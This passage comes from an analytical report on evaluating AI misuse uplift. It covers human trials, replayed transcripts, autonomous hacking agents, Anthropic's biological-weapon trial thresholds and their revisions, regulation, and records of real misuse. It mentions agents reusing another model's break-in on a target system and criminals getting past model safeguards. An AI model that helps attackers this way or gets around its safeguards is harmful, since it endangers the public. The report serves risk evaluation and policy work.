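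A model simulating a novice also has to leave out knowledge that a novice would lack. It may have been trained on thousands of biology papers, so its questions may include details that a real beginner wouldn't know to mention. It won't act discouraged after three weeks of failure unless researchers instruct it to, and they then need to know how often real people get discouraged. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. For misuse, the smaller set should include some tasks that the simulated users failed, in case people can do them.

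### Asking new models old questions

In a replay, researchers send the questions from an old trial to a new model, so they don't have to invent a user. Rodriguez and colleagues used Active Site's transcripts to compare advice from 2025 and 2026 models, and found that the newer models avoided several earlier mistakes. Replay keeps the vague wording and omissions of real beginners' questions, which are hard to simulate. It is also cheap enough to repeat for every release.

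From the second message on, what a participant writes depends on the old model's replies. Suppose a participant asked how to join two pieces of DNA, received bad advice, and then asked why the result looked wrong. A new model that gave good advice would never have received the second question. Researchers can use only the first message of each conversation, but then they miss the troubleshooting. They can also show the new model the old conversation, including the bad advice, and ask it to continue. That is a useful test of whether it can correct another model's mistake, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone used the new model from the start. A simulated user could take over after the first reply, although it would introduce errors of its own.

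Old transcripts also contain few questions about the later steps of a task, because few people reached them. Only 29 of the 77 people in Active Site's AI group found a workable combination of DNA and method for cloning. With better advice, many more would have reached the hands-on stage, and some would have had problems that nobody in 2025 got far enough to ask about.

Replay can estimate how often a new model would give correct advice, but only tests with people can show how often they follow it and then succeed in the laboratory. Suppose the old model gave correct advice to 50% of people, 80% of those followed it, and 40% of those who followed it succeeded in the laboratory. The overall success rate would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 16%. If replay shows that a new model would give correct advice to 90%, the same calculation gives about 29%. But the people who got bad advice from the old model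 may have asked worse questions because they understood less, and they may also be worse at laboratory work. If only 20% of them succeeded after following good advice, the overall rate would be about 22%.

Researchers can check one of these assumptions with the old data by grading the advice each participant received and seeing whether people with better advice got further. If they did, a higher replay score is a reason to expect more uplift, though more able participants may also have received better advice because of the questions they asked. If good advice made little difference in the original trial, a higher score for the new model would give little reason to expect people to finish more of the work.

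### Agents that do the whole task

An agent that can finish a task by itself doesn't need a participant to ask good questions or follow advice, so researchers can test it without simulating anyone. They can also run the test as soon as they have the model.

RAND's hacking challenges are the clearest case. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run programs and carry out long tasks. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved even the challenges that almost nobody had finished in the human trial by Aguirre and colleagues. Anyone forecasting from the earlier participants' results would have badly underestimated what a novice could get done a few months later, because they would have assumed that the novice still had to do the work.

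In the retest, one model found and used the progress that a different model had left on a target system, which saved it time and money. The earlier run may therefore partly explain the low cost. Human trials usually avoid this flaw by giving everyone a fresh start. Sperisen and colleagues warn that real attackers' agents might also exploit systems that someone else has already broken into and the owners haven't fully repaired.

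Evidence from a live competition also suggests that people can hold AI back. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges. These participants had an AI assistant and handed it larger parts of the work as the contest went on. Tang and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that poor prompts and missing context often limited the participants more than the model's reasoning did. The best agent working alone solved 12 challenges for about $96 and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place.

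But the result of an AI-alone test depends heavily on the software around the model. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the four agent systems in the contest solved 12, 11, 7 and 3 challenges. An evaluator who tried only the weakest system would have concluded that the model could solve about a sixth of the challenges. Choosing good agent software is now as important as recruiting suitable participants for a human trial, and an attacker may find better software than the evaluator did.

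Human help still improved the best agent's result. Its developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional expert help. It then solved two that more computing time hadn't solved, raising its score to 5,700, which would have won the contest. In one case, the agent had wasted its budget trying to run a program that needed a display, which its environment didn't have. A person with relevant experience told it to study the code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The comparison with the human teams favors the assisted agent, because its developers knew which challenges had gone wrong and the teams had no second chance.

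An attacker can choose whether to work with a model or hand it the whole task. If A is the AI's success rate alone, B is that of people with AI and H is that of people without it, the uplift for an attacker who chooses well is approximately

max(A, B) − H

When A is higher than B, the AI-alone score is the better guide to the danger, but only if an attacker could start and run the agent as the evaluator did, with the same access and safeguards. This is most likely for tasks that are done entirely on a computer and give a clear sign of success, so the agent can tell when to stop or try again.

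Another advantage of testing agents is that researchers can repeat attempts without recruiting anyone. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in a UK government test in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 67% of the time. Ten attempts are too few to establish the 20% precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%), but researchers can narrow the range by running the agent more times. A real attacker might get fewer chances, because a failed attempt could alert the network's defenders. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders, who may have their own AI.

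Human trials remain useful even when agents do all the work, because researchers still need to measure H. RAND's retest was informative largely because the earlier trial had shown how few people could finish without an agent. Researchers can reuse such a baseline for several generations of models if the comparison tools haven't changed much, so a good trial's no-AI results may stay useful long after its AI results are out of date.

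People limit the result much more in biology. An agent can choose DNA pieces or write a protocol, but somebody usually has to obtain the materials, handle them and report what happened. Robots can do some of that work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Few attackers would have such a laboratory, and a laboratory that sells its services could check its customers and their orders. For someone working alone at a bench, testing only the AI can show how good the plan is but not whether the person can carry it out.

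The most useful human trials may now be ones where people supervise agents. Most past trials gave beginners a chatbot and tested whether they could do the work with its advice. A trial with agents would test whether people can choose a workable goal, notice when the agent is stuck, and supply something it can't get by itself. Experts may be much better at this than beginners, as the help in the hacking contest suggests, so the trial should include both. It should also run the agent alone on the same tasks with the same budget, to show whether the supervisors helped.

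## How human trials enter release decisions and regulation

After a trial, the company must decide whether the measured help is large enough to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has run the best-documented series of company trials, so its decisions in 2025 and 2026 are a good example of how a company uses the results.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic ran two trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The participants in one trial were Anthropic employees, and those in the other were recruited through the contractor Sepal. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the AI group also had a version of the model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

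For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, Anthropic repeated the exercise with outside participants, in groups of eight to ten. These are the average scores:

| Model | Participants | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sepal | 24% | 50% | About 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | About 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Sepal and Mercor | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
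| Claude Opus 4 | Sepal and Mercor | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had set limits in advance. In the first round, an average of 80% in the AI group would have indicated that the model had reached the threshold for ASL-3 protections. A separate threat analysis suggested that a fivefold gain in a realistic trial would add significant risk, while a gain of up to 2.8 times would be acceptable. Anthropic also applied these two figures to written plans, a choice it considered conservative because writing a plan is much easier than carrying one out.

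No model could have reached the fivefold limit, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. That left the limit of 2.8, which corresponds to an average score of about 70%. Opus 4 stayed below it, so its result was acceptable on a literal reading, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

That caution was reasonable given how few people took part. Anthropic gives the Opus 4 average as 63% ± 13% and the control average as 25% ± 13%. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4 if these are 95% margins of error, or from about 1.8 to 3.6 if they are standard deviations for groups of nine, and both ranges include 2.8.

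Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to apply stricter safeguards to its next most advanced model in any case, partly to get practice before they became necessary. The trial therefore did not trigger them by itself. The safeguards included classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, along with stronger security against model theft. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it still hadn't determined whether the model needed the safeguards. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called this the first real test of the company's 2023 pledge not to release certain models until it had safety measures able to constrain them.

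The other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. It scored 0.83 on one automated virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous capability, but 0.72 on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and far below the limit of 27. The trial was probably most useful for distinguishing Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, which kept the older protections. That comparison was imperfect because participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

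### Two ratios for the same model

The Opus 4 system card lists a ratio of 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 2.1, although the model's abilities hadn't changed. Anthropic attributes the new figure to an updated marking scheme from Deloitte, without explaining what changed. A new scheme could lower the ratio by giving more marks for things anyone can find online, or by penalising mistakes that the model's users tended to make.

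The revision changes how large the step to Opus 4 looks. The ratio rose by about 20% relative to 2.1, but by about 65% relative to 1.53, which is the fairer comparison.

The limits of 2.8 and 5 stayed the same when the marking scheme changed. If the old scheme raised Opus 4's ratio by the same proportion as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5 under the old scheme, exceeding the lower limit. Nobody outside the company can check this, because it depends on which marks changed. But a limit on the ratio means little unless the company keeps the same marking scheme or recalculates the limit whenever the scheme changes.

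Security is a good reason to keep the scheme private, but a weaker reason for other omissions. The description of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials doesn't give the number of participants. Neither system card reports how well the graders agreed, or how the threat analysis produced the figures 2.8 and 5. Anthropic says its best estimates of real-world uplift come from a probabilistic model, which it hasn't published. It withholds some biological thresholds and results as sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with its outside red-teamers and testing partners. Paskov and colleagues cite the company's work as an example of published trials that leave out key details of their methods for safety reasons.

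### Trials with PhD-level biologists

By the end of 2025 Anthropic was also testing people with much more training. For Claude Opus 4.5, it asked PhD-level experts to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the task and a marking scheme with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable. Before the trial, Anthropic said that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the AI group, would be an important signal of growing capability.

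Opus 4.5 came close to the first of these, with a ratio of 1.97. A trial with only about ten people per group can't distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from one of 2.03. Opus 4.5's users averaged 5.8 critical failures, further from the limit.

The time allowed also affected the ratio. The groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, while those in the earlier Opus 4 trial had two, and the extra time helped the control group as well. The control group's average, calculated from the published ratios, was about 0.34 in the longer trial and 0.27 in the shorter one. Anthropic correctly compared each model with its own control group. With the older control group, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4, and the model would have exceeded the limit because of the difference in schedule.

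In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release generally. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence, and each had 16 hours. Together with the earlier trials, it gives this series:

| Who wrote the protocol | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 1.32 |
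| People with Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 1.82 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 (5.6 in the later card) | 1.97 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | Not in the card's text |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | Not in the card's text |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 4.0 | Not applicable |

Secondary accounts of the Mythos Preview results give an average score of 0.64 with the model but differ on the control group's score. One gives 0.37 and another 0.27, so the AI group would have scored about 1.7 or 2.4 times as high. The system card's text confirms neither figure, but it does state that the AI group wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, which had only six people.

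The critical failures are more informative here because they indicate how far a protocol is from working. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and even the best one had two critical failures. The model alone did about as well as the 12 biologists using it, so it is doubtful that they added much to its work, although five AI-alone runs are too few to be sure.

Since November, Anthropic had changed its standard for a notable result from an average of fewer than 4.5 failures, for Opus 4.5, to fewer than 1.8, for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the old standard but was far above the new limit.

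There is a case for the change. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the old limit, which it called very conservative, and a protocol with four fatal errors is still far from working. The company had also treated the trial in 2025 as evidence about help for state programmes, but by 2026 it treated it as evidence about known weapons, which is a lower threshold. Anthropic applied strong safeguards to Mythos Preview anyway, so the new standard probably didn't leave the model less protected. Still, when a company loosens a limit between two models and the second would have crossed the old one, it should publish the result under both limits.

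A second exercise with Mythos Preview tested novel threats. Ten biologists using the model had up to 16 hours to describe a credible catastrophic scenario, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plan would work. They found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but doesn't describe a control group working without the model, so the experts had to estimate the uplift rather than measure it by comparison.

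### Evidence for the newest models

Anthropic has continued human testing, but controlled comparisons seem to carry less weight in its decisions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still has a section on human-run evaluations of biological and chemical risk. For Mythos 5.2, the company used people's estimates of the uplift instead of a control group. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI described expert red-teaming and automated tests. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Google with no human uplift trial.

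Part of the reason is that trial results affect fewer decisions once a company has accepted that its models can help make known weapons. Anthropic writes that it may examine a threshold in less detail if the safeguards for it are already in place. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the practical decision was which safeguards to apply to which users. The two are the same model with different safeguards. The general public gets Fable 5.1, which blocks more requests, while vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1.

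This approach is sensible for the lower threshold, where another trial would probably confirm what the company already assumes. It is less satisfactory for novel weapons, where Anthropic relies heavily on experts' opinions. It asked more than a dozen experts to rate the help from Mythos Preview from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have counted a 4 from at least a third of them as a meaningful signal, but none gave that rating, and the median was 2. Such ratings can't show whether a less experienced team would recognise the model's good ideas.

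Human trials could also help answer questions that automated tests sometimes leave open. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the model scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. A trial with consenting people as targets and harmless topics could reduce that uncertainty.

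### What the thresholds ask for

Developers describe their thresholds in words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", so it isn't obvious which trial results would count as crossing them:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Point of comparison | Trial result that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Tools available in 2023 | In 2025, an average score of 80% or a fivefold gain |
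| Anthropic, novel weapons | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Tools available in 2023 | For Mythos Preview, one plan that was credible, heavily uplifted and clearly beyond earlier models |
| OpenAI, known biological threats | Novices | Tools available in 2021 | No figure in the wording |
| Google, cyberattacks | Not specified in the pledge | Not specified in the pledge | No figure in the wording |

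The last row comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who quote Google's promise to track whether its models assist with "high impact cyber attacks". They argue that the companies use incompatible tasks, marking criteria and reports when testing their promises, so nobody can properly compare the results.

The wording of a threshold also affects who should take part in a trial. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree, but its virology trials used people with PhDs. If the PhDs fail even with the model's help, less trained people would probably fail too, so the trial can support a claim that the model is below the threshold. But success by PhDs doesn't show whether someone with only an undergraduate degree could succeed. A trial for OpenAI's threshold would need novices.

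A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it can "significantly help" a capable group cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admits that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already do this, because they make people generally more productive. It therefore interpreted the threshold as requiring a major change in what attackers can do, comparable to having constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably rewrite the policy to match.

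The narrower interpretation better fits the danger the policy addresses, since a tool that saves a weapons team an hour of reading shouldn't count the same as one that solves its hardest problem. But Anthropic settled on it while assessing a model that would have failed the literal test. Outsiders can't know whether the company would have chosen the same interpretation for a weaker model.

### From a range to a yes or no

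Uplift is a matter of degree, and a trial only estimates it. If a model's true ratio were 3.5, a trial as small as the one for Opus 4 would still give an estimate below 2.8 between 12% and 22% of the time, depending on how one reads Anthropic's margins. If the true ratio were 2.3, the estimate would be above 2.8 between 15% and 25% of the time.

A company could allow for this by requiring the whole confidence interval, not just the central estimate, to lie below the limit. Opus 4 would have failed such a test under either reading of the margins. Sonnet 4 would have been borderline, because the upper end of its interval is about 2.5 under one reading and 3.0 under the other. Anthropic would have needed about four times as many people to make the intervals half as wide.

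Missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than a false alarm, which would mainly restrict legitimate users unnecessarily. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some harmless conversations and add a moderate computing cost. It planned exemptions for vetted users and said it might return to the older protections if it found that Opus 4 did not need the new ones.

A company that hosts its own model has a strong reason to be cautious, because it can remove an unnecessary safeguard later. Safeguards can still hinder legitimate work, such as that of a biologist whose vaccine research keeps triggering a filter, and they hinder more of it as the restrictions spread to more subjects. Withholding a model altogether deprives users of much more, so it should require stronger evidence than adding a classifier.

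That supports having several levels of response instead of one threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues propose something similar for regulators, with mandatory review when a ratio exceeds a set value or a model shows a new kind of capability. This would be difficult to put into law. A legal limit of 2 would have triggered a review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet under Deloitte's first marking scheme but not under its second, and a company that could choose the scheme would have a strong incentive to choose the second. A regulator would have to specify the task, the control group, the time allowed and the marking scheme as well as the ratio.

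### Legal requirements

Current laws are much less specific. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Because benchmarks are also evaluations, these requirements don't in themselves force a company to run human trials.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists human uplift studies among its examples of suitable evaluation methods, together with benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. A company can therefore use a human trial as evidence or choose another method. California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. If an assessment includes a human trial, the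 summary can easily leave out the number of participants or how closely the graders agreed.

The legal meaning of "catastrophic" may also be broader than the meaning a company uses to design its trials. In its own policy, Anthropic uses the word for harms such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. For regulatory purposes, the word includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's biological trials concentrate on the largest harms, such as pandemics. A model might add little to anyone's ability to start a pandemic and still help with a chemical attack that kills 60 people. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on the British and American government institutes for that analysis. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons tested Mythos Preview, but the company described no controlled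 trial.

### Standards for reporting

A reporting standard could fill some of the gaps that the laws leave. The first version of one such standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. It formally covers only benchmarks and treats human uplift studies as a different method. An appendix offers preliminary guidance on human trials, but a company could fully follow the main standard without reporting anything about them.

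Many of the criteria would apply to human trials with little change. Developers should state in advance which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability. When they report the results, they should identify the exact model version, describe the graders and how well they agreed, and give a measure of uncertainty. They should also disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation.

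Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 would do fairly well on some of these criteria, because the company published its limits, average scores, margins and approximate group sizes. It would do worse on grading, because Anthropic named Deloitte but didn't describe the individual graders or how much they agreed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses this trial as an example of a test that can provide valuable information but has limited value if outsiders can't examine the method.

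The standard measures only how well a developer reports a test. A fully disclosed trial with eight people and an unsuitable task would still be weak, but readers could see that it was weak, which is often impossible now. For human trials, I would add three items to the list, because the Anthropic cases show that they are important: the number of participants in each group, the time they had, and any change to the marking scheme or limits since the last trial.

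### Records of real misuse

Developers also learn about misuse from what people do with their models. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic mentions two cases that it discovered and disrupted in 2025. Cybercriminals had used models to help extort victims, and a group that Anthropic believes was state-sponsored had partly automated an espionage campaign.

Unlike trials, such cases can confirm that people with harmful intentions do use these models, that some get past the safeguards, and that they find the help useful enough to continue. They also show what kind of user and software a realistic trial should include. Anthropic hasn't set a formal capability threshold for cyberattacks, because it doubts that a single attack would be catastrophic by its policy's definition. But it said that such cases might require it to reconsider how it assesses and limits the risk. In cybersecurity, then,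 records of misuse may influence policy at least as much as trials do.

Reports of detected misuse can't measure uplift because they have no control group. Extortionists who used AI might have succeeded without it, more slowly or against fewer victims, or might never have tried. Developers also see only part of the activity. Anthropic notes that privacy and data-retention rules limit its monitoring, and a developer has no record when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A rise in detected cases could mean more misuse, better detection or more users.

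The absence of cases is even harder to interpret when attacks are rare. Suppose that AI doubled the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of three years without an attack would still be 94%, compared with 97% if AI had made no difference. Three years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence that the models are safe.

Hacking is common enough for records of attacks to be more informative, particularly if companies and governments combine them. Investigators could compare attackers who used AI with similar ones who didn't, looking at how many victims they reached and how quickly. Attackers choose whether to use AI, so as in any study without random assignment, differences between the groups might have other causes. The comparison would still help researchers check whether the tasks in their trials resemble what attackers try to do.
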